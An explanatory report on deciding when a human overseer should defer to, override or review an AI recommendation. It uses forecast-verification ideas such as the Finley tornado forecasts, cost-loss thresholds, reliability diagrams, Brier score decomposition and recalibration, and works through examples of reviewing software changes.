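# When a Human Overseer Should Defer to an AI Recommendation: Forecast Quality, Forecast Value and Cost-Based Thresholds

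## Why an accurate adviser can be useless to the person it advises

Forecast verification is the branch of meteorology that compares forecasts with the weather that followed. Its practitioners distinguish the quality of forecasts, which is how well they match events, from their value, which is how much they improve a particular user's decisions. Anyone who must decide whether to act on an AI system's advice needs the same distinction. The distinction goes back to a dispute about tornado forecasts in 1884.

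In the spring of that year Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then issued the country's weather forecasts, ran an experiment. For each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States he forecast, twice a day from March to May, whether the coming hours (usually eight) would bring a tornado. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

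| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Tornado" forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| "No tornado" forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

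Finley's forecasts were still more useful than a constant "no". A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and fewer than 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so they gave people new information about the risk. A constant "no" gives them none, because they know in advance what it will be. Finley's forecasts gave warning of 28 tornadoes that a constant "no" would have missed, but they also raised 72 needless alarms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless alarm does and how much a warning prevents, and the percentage of correct forecasts doesn't measure either.

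The Signal Corps stopped forecasting tornadoes in 1887 because it believed the predictions would do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the US National Weather Service (NWS) in *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. This was a claim about the forecasts' value, so measuring their accuracy could not have settled whether it was right.

Several people proposed better scores, but these did not settle the question either. From the same table, Gilbert's formula, which removes the hits that chance alone would produce, gives 0.216. One by the philosopher C. S. Peirce gives 0.523, and one by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle gives 0.142. Doolittle came to think that correcting percentages like Finley's for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Peirce also wrote down an expression for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment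 of what a weather forecast is worth. In 1890 a writer named Nichols supplied the comparison that such a calculation needs, between how people fare when they use the forecasts and how they would have fared on ordinary weather lore.

### Three kinds of goodness

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three meanings of "good". Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they issue. Quality is the match between the forecasts and what then happens. Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers gain by using the forecasts. Outsiders can measure quality from a record of forecasts and outcomes. Consistency is harder to check because they cannot see the forecaster's private judgement, and to assess value they must know something about the user.

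A forecast can have high quality and little value, or the reverse. The website *Forecast verification*, which meteorologists maintain, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but almost no use to anyone. The reverse can happen when a model predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region and storms do form there, but not in the spots the model indicated. That forecast would score poorly on standard measures, yet a forecaster preparing a public bulletin might find it very valuable.

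*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's summary that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing what users decide. Suppose two people hear Finley's tornado forecasts. The first has a precaution that costs so much that it is worth taking only if a tornado is more likely than not. A "tornado" forecast means a 28% chance, so this person never takes the precaution. The second has a precaution so cheap that it is worth taking even at a 0.5% chance. A "no tornado" forecast still leaves a chance of nearly 1%, so this person always takes the precaution. Both learn something true about the weather, but the forecasts are worth nothing to them because no forecast changes what they do. The forecasts benefit only people whose precautions fall between these extremes.

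An adviser's usefulness also depends on what the user already knows. Murphy recounts that in 1893 the climatologist Wladimir Köppen observed that someone may call the most successful warnings useless because he could have predicted the bad weather just as well himself.

Two forecasters with similar accuracy scores can differ in their value to users, and the better choice can vary from one user to another. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared the conventional weather model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen. They simulated growers who must decide whether to protect plants from frost, and varied both the temperature at which the plants die and the relative cost of protecting needlessly and failing to protect. The two models performed about equally on standard measures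 of temperature forecasts 15 days ahead, but the growers' costs differed a good deal more. With hardy plants, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% relative to the conventional one; with plants that die at milder temperatures, it raised costs by up to 11%.

The growers were simulated, their costs were plausible but invented, and the forecasts covered a single year, so the percentages are weak evidence about anything outside this experiment. The mechanism probably applies elsewhere. A standard score averages errors over all temperatures, while a grower cares about errors near the temperature where the decision changes. In a third task, deciding how much wind power to promise in advance, the choice depended on the whole range of wind speeds, and Raeth and Ludwig found only small differences between the models.

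### The overseer's choices

An AI system that recommends what to do in a particular case is in the forecaster's position. The overseer is the person or body with authority to accept or reject the recommendation. For example, an AI might review proposed changes to a program and recommend either accepting each change or holding it back. A faulty change is a nuisance if only the company's own staff use the program, but the same fault could be very expensive if the program handles payments. The overseers of these two programs might therefore have good reason to treat the same advice differently, even if it is equally accurate for both.

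Each overseer can defer to the AI by acting as it recommends, override it by acting against its recommendation, or review the case, which means spending time, money or both on a closer human look before acting.

Machine-learning researchers use "defer" in nearly the opposite sense. In "learning to defer", a problem that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to a paper by Madras and colleagues, the machine hands a case to a human expert when the human is predicted to do better. The usual aim, as *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes it, is to keep down the total loss from prediction errors and the cost of consulting the human. In this report, "defer" always means that the human goes along with the machine, and handing a case to a human counts as review.

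When people review advice before acting, its value also depends on how it affects their own search for information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice, chooses how much further information to pay for, and then acts. In that model, the final decision can be worse with the advice than without it.

Advice can also be good and make little measurable difference to the people it is meant to help. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) worked with or without a language model built into the patient record. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs from cases that had triggered its most serious alert and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The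 officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in the rest. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI group's favour, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect.

That advice may still have had some value. The officers who had it recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, and treatment failure was rare enough that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is also unclear how much of the missing effect comes from advice that officers did not take, since a patient's recovery depends on much besides the consultation. Still, a hospital manager who saw only the 91.8% would have formed the wrong expectation about outcomes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy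 but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians answering dermatology questions, reports a different problem. The advice had value overall, but it also led physicians to trust it where they should not have.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) measures the value of advice as the losses from the human's decisions alone minus the losses when human and AI decide together, including those from resolving their disagreements. This is close to what Nichols proposed in 1890. Meteorologists normally start instead from a user who knows only the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. An AI could easily beat the base rate and still add nothing for an experienced engineer, who is like Köppen's man who could have predicted the bad weather himself.

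### A recommendation or a probability

An AI can advise an overseer to "hold this change back" or report that "this change has a 6% chance of causing a failure". The recommendation depends on a judgement about how much risk is too much, made by someone other than the overseer, perhaps the developer or whoever labelled the training data. If the AI gives the probability instead, the overseer can make that judgement. Nichols argued that a chance large enough to justify a tornado warning might be too small to justify an ordinary weather prediction, because the importance of the event matters as well as its likelihood. The modern version of his point is to protect when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection prevents.

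A yes/no recommendation suits users whose costs fit the cut-off built into it, but can be of little use to others. Palmer and Richardson show this with two kinds of ECMWF forecast of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014. The first was a single high-resolution forecast, which amounts to a yes or a no. The second was an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of them that predicted rain served as the probability of rain. For users whose precautions were either very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often it rains. The ensemble helped a much wider range of users and was worth more than the single forecast to all of them.

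Some of that advantage may come from the ensemble containing more information about the weather. But the single forecast also becomes more valuable when forecasters use its past errors to attach probabilities to it, so the format accounts for part of the difference. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a tornado is 28% and announces "tornado" misreports their own judgment. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy calling the practice of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", one that generally reduces forecast quality and value as much as anything could.

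A probability does not help much if nobody has worked out what to do with it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that gave schools a risk category (low, moderate or high) and an estimated probability of graduating on time for each pupil in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never told schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did in response. It is therefore hard to say whether even excellent probabilities improved any pupil's prospects.

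### Two literatures and the steps ahead

The tools for doing better come from forecast verification and from research on how people make decisions with AI. Meteorologists have developed the mathematics of forecast value further, but they often assume, as Raeth and Ludwig do, that the user always takes the best action given the forecast. Researchers on human-AI decisions have studied what real people do with advice, including how they sometimes ignore good advice.

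Machine learning and weather forecasting draw only partly on each other's work. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), a machine-learning paper, cites a 1955 article on the economic utility of weather forecasts alongside decision curve analysis, a method from medicine for judging whether a prediction is worth using. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites a 1973 paper by Murphy on scoring probabilities. Raeth and Ludwig apply an idea from machine learning to weather models. The idea is "decision calibration", which is the match between the costs a user expects from a forecast and the costs that user then bears. Separate fields tend to duplicate work, and forecast verification has long done so. For example, Doolittle published a skill score in 1888 that Heidke proposed again in 1926. The score came to be named after Heidke, and *Forecast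 verification* also lists it as Cohen's kappa.

An overseer starts by writing down what each kind of mistake costs. Those costs determine a threshold, the probability of harm above which protective action is worth taking, whatever the AI recommends. The overseer then checks the AI's probabilities against outcomes, for instance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. With the costs and the checked probabilities, the overseer can calculate how much the advice is worth compared with knowing only the base rate. Overseers with different costs, like those of the internal tool and the payment system, have to do this separately even when they share one AI. Some cases will fall close enough to the threshold that a review may be worth its cost. Somebody also has to record the advice, the decision and the outcome, because otherwise nobody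 can find out later whether deferring helped.

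## Writing down the costs and deriving a threshold

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 proposed software changes, of which 100 are faulty. An overseer can release each change or hold it back. Holding a change costs C, mostly in delay, whether or not the change is faulty. Releasing a faulty change costs L, and releasing a sound one costs nothing.

| | Change is faulty | Change is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
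| Hold | C | C |
| Release | L | 0 |

L is only twice C for the overseer of the internal tool, but 50 times C for the overseer of the payment system. Meteorologists call this arrangement of costs the cost-loss model. In their version, the event is bad weather, and the user either pays for protection or risks the loss.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a particular change is faulty. An overseer who holds it pays C for certain. An overseer who releases it pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which on average comes to

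p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL.

Holding is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule: hold when

p > C/L.

The threshold is 50% for the internal tool and 2% for the payment system. If a change has a 10% chance of being faulty, releasing it costs an average of 0.2C on the internal tool and 5C on the payment system. Holding it costs C on either, so the internal tool's overseer should release it and the payment system's overseer should hold it.

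The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so it suits overseers who can absorb an occasional loss. A separate section covers very rare and very large losses. The rule also depends on p being correct, so overseers have reason to check an AI's stated probabilities before using them.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on the effectiveness of weather warnings. J. C. Thompson and G. W. Brier published a formal derivation in their 1955 article on the economic utility of forecasts, which machine-learning researchers now cite. Murphy used the model in papers from 1966 and 1977, and Stephenson's *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (2025) still starts from it.

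### What the ratio is for real users

Researchers have estimated C/L for only a few real activities. Richardson lists four:

| Activity | C/L | Loss as a multiple of the cost of protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drying raisins | 0.03 | 33 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 | 20 to 50 |
| Loading fuel on aircraft | 0.01 to 0.12 | 8 to 100 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 8 |

Stephenson treats a ratio of 0.1 as typical for users of weather warnings. These users may not be representative, since people with a lot to lose are probably the most likely to consult warnings. Still, the payments overseer's ratio of 0.02 would be unremarkable among them, while the internal tool's 0.5 is far outside their range.

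A yes/no forecast usually predicts whichever outcome is more likely. Thompson (1972) observed in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* that a forecaster who does this in effect gives every user a ratio of 0.5. Many AI classifiers have the same default. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) points out that choosing the more likely class amounts to using a 50% threshold, which is wrong whenever the two kinds of error have different costs. Developers may not notice the problem, because their tests often don't vary the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluations either fixed one threshold or scored only a set number of top-ranked cases. Unless the developer has documented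 a different threshold, an overseer should suspect that "release" means only "more likely sound than faulty".

Thompson's records of 915 precipitation forecasts for Seattle, issued 36 hours ahead, illustrate the cost of a wrong threshold. Rain or snow followed 309 of the forecasts. Suppose a user's loss is five times the cost of protection, C, so that the right threshold is 20%. Protecting every time would have cost this user 915C. With a 50% threshold, the user would have taken 215 precautions and been unprotected in 157 wet periods, for a total of 1,000C. With the 20% threshold, the user would have taken 464 precautions and been unprotected in 61 wet periods, for a total of 769C. The forecasts were therefore useful to this user at the 20% threshold, but using them at 50% would have been worse than ignoring them and always protecting.

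### Two kinds of error

The basic model assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Richardson also gives a general version, in which each of the four combinations of action and outcome has its own cost:

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect | a | b |
| Do not protect | c | d |

Protecting costs pa + (1 − p)b on average, and not protecting costs pc + (1 − p)d. Protecting is cheaper when

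p(c − a) > (1 − p)(b − d).

The difference c − a is the extra cost of not having protected when the event occurs. This is the cost of a miss, M. The difference b − d is the extra cost of having protected when nothing happens, which is the cost of a false alarm, F. Putting these in and solving for p gives

p > F / (F + M).

Only differences between costs matter here. Anything the overseer pays in all four cases, such as the AI's subscription fee, cancels out.

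In the software example, a false alarm costs C. A miss costs L − C, because an overseer who releases a faulty change loses L but saves the holding cost C. The two add up to L, so F/(F + M) is C/L again.

The two forms are easy to confuse. "A miss is twice as bad" could mean that L = 2C, which gives a threshold of 50%, or that M = 2F, which gives a threshold of one third. *Sample Complexity* uses the second meaning in a medical screening example. Confusing the two changes the threshold very little when the loss is 50 times the cost, but quite a lot when it is twice the cost.

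Medicine uses the same formula. Pauker and Kassirer compare the net harm H of treating a healthy patient with the net benefit B of treating a sick one, and recommend treatment when the probability of disease exceeds H/(H + B). H is the cost of a false alarm, and B is the cost of a miss, because a missed patient loses the benefit of treatment. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, adds the option of a diagnostic test. There are then two thresholds, and testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease lies between them. Review can similarly be worthwhile for an overseer when the probability is near the threshold.

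The two-error form is also easier to use when neither action is obviously the protective one. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal sequence of offers or be taken out. Wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence costs 1 unit, and in the main analysis wrongly taking one out costs half a unit. The best policy is then to keep a kidney in sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

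An overseer who tells a language model both costs and lets it apply the formula should also ask for its probability and compare that with the threshold independently. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested language models on this kind of decision by having them report a probability along with their chosen action, then checking whether the action followed from the probability. The models failed even in this simple setting before they were trained for it.

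### When protection only partly works

If protection costs C but prevents only a share s of the loss L, the cost of a miss is sL − C and the threshold rises to C/(sL). If holding a faulty payments change prevented only half of the damage, perhaps because half of such faults were released later anyway, that overseer's threshold would be 4% instead of 2%.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and has a 1% chance of an equally bad side effect. The drug is worth taking only for patients whose heart attack risk is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%.

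The adjustment can be much larger. For Thompson's study, Gerald Shreve, an aeronautics professor, consulted aircraft operators and put the costs of flight planning on a scale from 0 to 1. A flight that plans for low cloud and carries extra fuel incurs a cost of 0.10 if the weather turns out fine. If cloud almost closes the destination, an unprepared flight incurs 1.00 and a prepared one 0.90. The precaution therefore saves 0.10 in bad weather and wastes 0.10 in good weather, so the threshold would be 50% if those were the only two possibilities. Dividing the cost of the precaution by the total loss gives only 10%, because it assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss.

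L therefore has to be the loss that protection can prevent, which people don't automatically report. Thompson's questionnaire asked businesses for their total weather losses and, separately, for those they could practically avoid with adequate warning. Scaled up to the whole United States, the answers came to about $12.7 billion a year in total losses and $5.3 billion in avoidable ones. Only about 250 organisations replied, some of them with guesses, so these figures are rough. At that ratio, an overseer who entered the total loss instead of the preventable loss would set the threshold at less than half its proper level.

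### What to do with a bare recommendation

The AI in the software example gives no probabilities. It recommends "release" for 950 changes and "hold" for the other 50, and engineers later establish which changes were faulty:

| AI's recommendation | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 950 | 61 | 6.4% |
| Hold | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

This record supplies the missing probabilities. If the AI recommends releasing a new change and the overseer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it is faulty is 6.4%. An overseer who has only the recommendation should therefore defer to "release" if the share of faulty changes among past "release" cases is below the threshold, and to "hold" if the share among past "hold" cases is above it.

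The internal-tool overseer should defer to both recommendations. Holding a change costs this overseer C. Releasing it costs 0.13C on average when the AI recommends release and 1.56C when the AI recommends holding.

The payments overseer should defer to "hold" but override "release", because releasing a payment with a 6.4% chance of losing 50C costs 3.2C on average, more than three times the cost of holding it. This overseer therefore holds every payment, so the recommendation on its own doesn't affect any decision.

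The payments overseer overrides the AI's "release" recommendations, which are right 94% of the time, but defers to its "hold" recommendations, which are right only 78% of the time. The overseer can expect 889 of the 950 changes the AI recommended releasing to be sound and still be right to hold them all, because a change is worth releasing only if its chance of being faulty is below 2%. The overseer has no way to pick out such changes. Separate probabilities for each change might provide one, if they are good enough.

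### Costs without prices

Many costs have no market price. Palmer and Richardson give the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane, where the loss includes human suffering. The model requires only the ratio of cost to loss, which people can often give even when they couldn't put a price on either one.

Vickers and colleagues show one way to get a threshold. A doctor might say that he would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. His threshold is then 10%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The payments team could similarly say how many changes it would hold, at most, to stop one faulty change, including the faulty change in the count. An answer of 50 means a threshold of 2%.

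An interviewer can also ask about the threshold directly. Nearly everyone would release a change with a 0.01% chance of being faulty and hold one with a 99% chance, so the questions can start at those extremes and move inwards until the overseer hesitates. The cost ratio follows from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not below it, and who therefore treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Asking for the ratio and the threshold separately shows whether they agree. Someone who says "ten times as bad" and also "only above 30%" hasn't settled on either, because a ratio of ten implies a threshold of about 9%.

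Richardson describes a more formal method. The overseer scores the best outcome 1 and the worst 0, and chooses between a certain intermediate outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst. In the software example, the intermediate outcome is the delay from holding a change, and the gamble is releasing it. The threshold is the chance of a fault at which the overseer has no preference between the two. This method doesn't require an estimate of L, but the threshold it gives reflects any dislike of risk as well as the costs.

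All of these methods elicit the costs as the person answering sees them. An engineer who would take the blame for an outage but not for a delay might give a lower threshold than the company would want.

### How much the estimates matter

Overseers rarely know C and L precisely, but they often don't need to. The best response to a bare recommendation changes only when the threshold crosses the share of faulty changes among cases with that recommendation. This happens when L is 15.6 times C for the AI's "release" cases and 1.28 times C for its "hold" cases. If L is between 1.28 and 15.6 times C, the overseer should defer to both recommendations. It is best to hold everything if L is more than 15.6 times C, and to release everything if L is less than 1.28 times C.

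The payments overseer's estimate of 50 could be three times too high without changing the decision. The internal-tool overseer has less margin for error in one direction. If holding a change cost 60% more than expected, with L unchanged, this overseer should release even the changes that the AI recommends holding. Any further effort on estimating costs should go into the cost of a delay.

The shares of faulty changes are also estimates. With samples of this size, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way for "release" and about 11 points for "hold". Neither of the resulting ranges includes either overseer's threshold.

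*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the same approach to the harder choice of how many AI agents in a committee must vote for a proposal before an organisation accepts it. It sets a plausible range for a ratio that combines the costs of the two errors with how common good and bad proposals are, then finds where in that range the best voting rule changes. The calculation is easy because each rule's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the ratio, so the best rule can change only where two lines cross.

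Other researchers report results for a range of cost ratios. The kidney study tries seven, from treating a wrongful removal as a tenth as bad as a wrongful retention to treating it as nine times as bad, which moves the threshold from 91% down to 10%. A range that wide helps show how a system behaves, but the range for an actual decision should include only ratios that someone could reasonably hold. Vickers and colleagues stop at a threshold of 20% for prostate biopsies because they think no doctor or patient could reasonably demand a higher risk before accepting one. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* bases its conclusions on thresholds from 5% to 30%, which correspond to a missed cancer being 19 to 2.33 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

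The threshold also affects how precise the probabilities need to be. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two assessments of the same question. When one source gives a probability of 30% and the other 80%, simple averaging gives 55%, while a formula that treats them as independent evidence gives 63%. Both are above 50%, so the internal-tool overseer would hold the change either way and need not decide which formula is right. An overseer with a threshold of 60% would have to decide, because only the second result is above it.

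## Checking the AI's probabilities: calibration, resolution and the Brier score

The payments overseer holds every change when the AI gives only a recommendation. Suppose the AI instead gives a probability for each change. Before comparing these probabilities with a threshold, the overseer should check the AI's probabilities for past changes against what happened.

Three advisers review the same 1,000 changes. Adviser A is the AI from the earlier example. It splits the 950 changes it recommended releasing into three groups, and gives the other 50 a 78% chance of being faulty. Adviser B is a competing system that gives every change one of two probabilities. Adviser A-biased matches A, except that it gives 1.5% to the 250 changes that A puts at 10%.

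| Adviser | Stated probability | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| A | 10% | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| A | 78% | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| A-biased (other groups as A) | 1.5% | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| B | 4% | 925 | 37 | 4% |
| B | 84% | 75 | 63 | 84% |

A and B are calibrated, because the share of faulty changes in each group equals the stated probability. A-biased is badly wrong about a quarter of the changes. The overseer can detect this only from a record of many cases, because even a change with a 1.5% chance of being faulty will occasionally be faulty.

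### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities. The first step is to sort past cases into bins by stated probability. *Forecast verification* gives the example of 0–5%, 5–15%, 15–25% and so on. Each bin becomes one point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases in which the event occurred on the vertical axis. It helps to write the number of cases beside each point and to draw the diagonal, where the observed frequency equals the stated probability.

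The stated probabilities were too high at points below the diagonal and too low at points above it. A-biased has a point well above the diagonal, where the stated probability was 1.5% and the observed event rate was 10%. The diagram also shows resolution, which is how far the forecasts sort cases into groups with different event rates. A flatter line through the points means lower resolution.

If 10% of changes are faulty, an adviser that gives every change a 10% chance of being faulty produces a single point on the diagonal. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseer choose which changes to hold. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same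 score.

The choice of bins can hide an error. A bin from 0 to 5% would combine A-biased's 1% and 1.5% groups into 850 changes with an average stated probability of 1.1%, of which 3.6% were faulty. The bin would show a gap of 2.5 percentage points, although the gap in the 1.5% group alone is 8.5 points. An overseer with a low threshold therefore needs narrow bins near that threshold.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses isotonic regression to set the bins from the data. This method sorts the cases by stated probability and assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Where the observed frequency falls from one group to the next, it merges neighbouring groups until no falls remain.

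### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score summarises the same record in one number, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the change is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and lower scores are better. A forecast of a 10% chance of a fault scores 0.81 if the change is faulty and 0.01 if it is sound. An adviser that gives 10% to all 1,000 changes averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

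In 1973 Murphy split this score into three terms. Suppose the adviser gives probability pₖ to a share wₖ of the cases, and the event occurs in a share qₖ of that group. Let q, without a subscript, be the base rate. The group's average score is

qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ².

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* sets out the derivation. Multiplying out the brackets, then adding and subtracting qₖ², gives

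(pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first part is the adviser's calibration error in that group. The second is the error that would remain even if the adviser had stated the group's true frequency. Averaged over all the groups, the second part equals q(1 − q) minus the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate. The whole score is therefore

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − q)² + q(1 − q),

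where Σ means adding up over the groups. The three terms are:

- **Reliability term**, Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)²: the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Despite its name it measures unreliability, and 0 is perfect.
- **Resolution**, Σ wₖ(qₖ − q)²: how widely the groups' event rates spread around the base rate. Higher is better, which is why it has a minus sign.
- **Uncertainty**, q(1 − q): the score from stating the base rate every time. It depends only on the cases, and here it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

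Adviser A's reliability term is zero, and its resolution is

0.6 × (0.01 − 0.10)² + 0.25 × (0.10 − 0.10)² + 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.05 × (0.78 − 0.10)² = 0.0320.

Its Brier score is therefore 0.09 − 0.0320 = 0.058. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Adviser | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for every change | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Bare recommendation, read as 6.4% or 78% | 0 | 0.0243 | 0.066 |
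| A-biased | 0.0018 | 0.0320 | 0.060 |
| A | 0 | 0.0320 | 0.058 |
| B | 0 | 0.0444 | 0.046 |

By this measure B is the best of the three advisers. Almost all of its resolution, 0.0411 of the 0.0444, comes from the 75 changes to which it assigns a probability of 84%. Squaring gives a lot of weight to groups far from the base rate, so A gains only 0.0049 in resolution for finding 600 changes with a tenth of the usual risk. B has no group below 4%, and whether that matters to an overseer depends on costs, which the next section covers.

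A-biased scores only 0.0018 worse than A, although it understates the risk of 250 changes by a factor of almost seven. The penalty is so small because the Brier score, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, is equivalent to averaging a forecast's losses over every threshold from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Mistaking 10% for 1.5% affects only users whose thresholds lie between those two figures, a span covering 8.5% of the range. Plain accuracy would not reveal the error at all, because with a 50% threshold A and A-biased both classify 928 of the 1,000 changes correctly.

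Two Brier scores are comparable only if the cases are equally uncertain. If 1% of changes were faulty instead of 10%, an adviser that always gave a probability of 1% would score 0.0099, far better than B does here, even though it could not distinguish faulty changes from sound ones. The usual way to correct for this is the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. It is 36% for A, 34% for A-biased and 49% for B.

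When two advisers assess the same cases, the uncertainty term cancels out of the difference between their Brier scores. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses this to split an agent's lead over a prediction market into a gain in resolution and a gain or loss in calibration. A model can have better resolution than another but worse calibration. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with a reliability term of 0.015 against 0.018. GPT-5 had the better resolution, at 0.076 against 0.067, and this advantage was three times as large as its deficit in calibration.

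AI researchers also call resolution "refinement", "discrimination" or "metacognitive sensitivity". To measure calibration, many papers report the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between stated and observed frequencies without squaring them. Like the reliability term, it does not measure resolution. It is 2.1 percentage points for A-biased.

### What recalibration can repair

An overseer who knows that events given a probability of "1.5%" have happened 10% of the time can read "1.5%" as 10% in future. Recalibration uses past cases to correct all of an adviser's probabilities in this way. The simplest of the standard methods in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, is histogram binning, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with the bin's observed frequency. Another, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. One shifts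 all the probabilities up or down, and the other pushes them towards the extremes or the middle. Isotonic regression can also recalibrate probabilities, by replacing them with the merged groups' frequencies.

The right correction method depends on the type of error. Isotonic regression would repair A-biased completely, because its four groups are already in the right order of risk. Platt scaling, fitted to the log-odds of the same 1,000 changes, would hardly help. The stated probabilities of 1% and 1.5% are so close together that its smooth curve can't map one to 1% and the other to 10%. The best fit gives about 3% and 4%. The reliability term falls only from 0.0018 to 0.0015, and the 600 changes that had the correct probability are now given one that is three times too high. Platt scaling works better on an adviser whose probabilities are consistently too extreme or too moderate. *AIA Forecaster*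 (2025), which describes a forecasting system built on language models, uses this kind of correction to counteract the models' biases.

Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more data, since each step in its curve is based on only part of the record. Both methods also assume that future cases resemble past ones. If the developer updates the AI, or programmers start submitting a different kind of change, the old translation may no longer be right.

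Recalibration can't raise resolution, though it can lower it by merging groups. B gives the same 4% probability to 925 changes, 37 of them faulty, and changing that number can't separate the faulty ones from the rest. In the formula, recalibration changes pₖ, which does not appear in the resolution term. Li and Steyvers (2025) conclude in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often fix calibration afterwards, while a model whose confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones usually needs a new architecture or different training.

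An overseer choosing between two advisers should therefore generally care more about resolution than calibration, provided there are enough past cases to recalibrate with. This condition is significant when the threshold is low.

### Why low probabilities are hard to check

Suppose an overseer has records of 100 changes that A gave a 1% chance of being faulty, and the true risk is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them is faulty, a 37% chance that exactly one is, and a 26% chance that two or more are, so the observed frequency could easily differ from 1%. If the true risk were 3%, there would still be a nearly 20% chance of seeing at most one faulty change.

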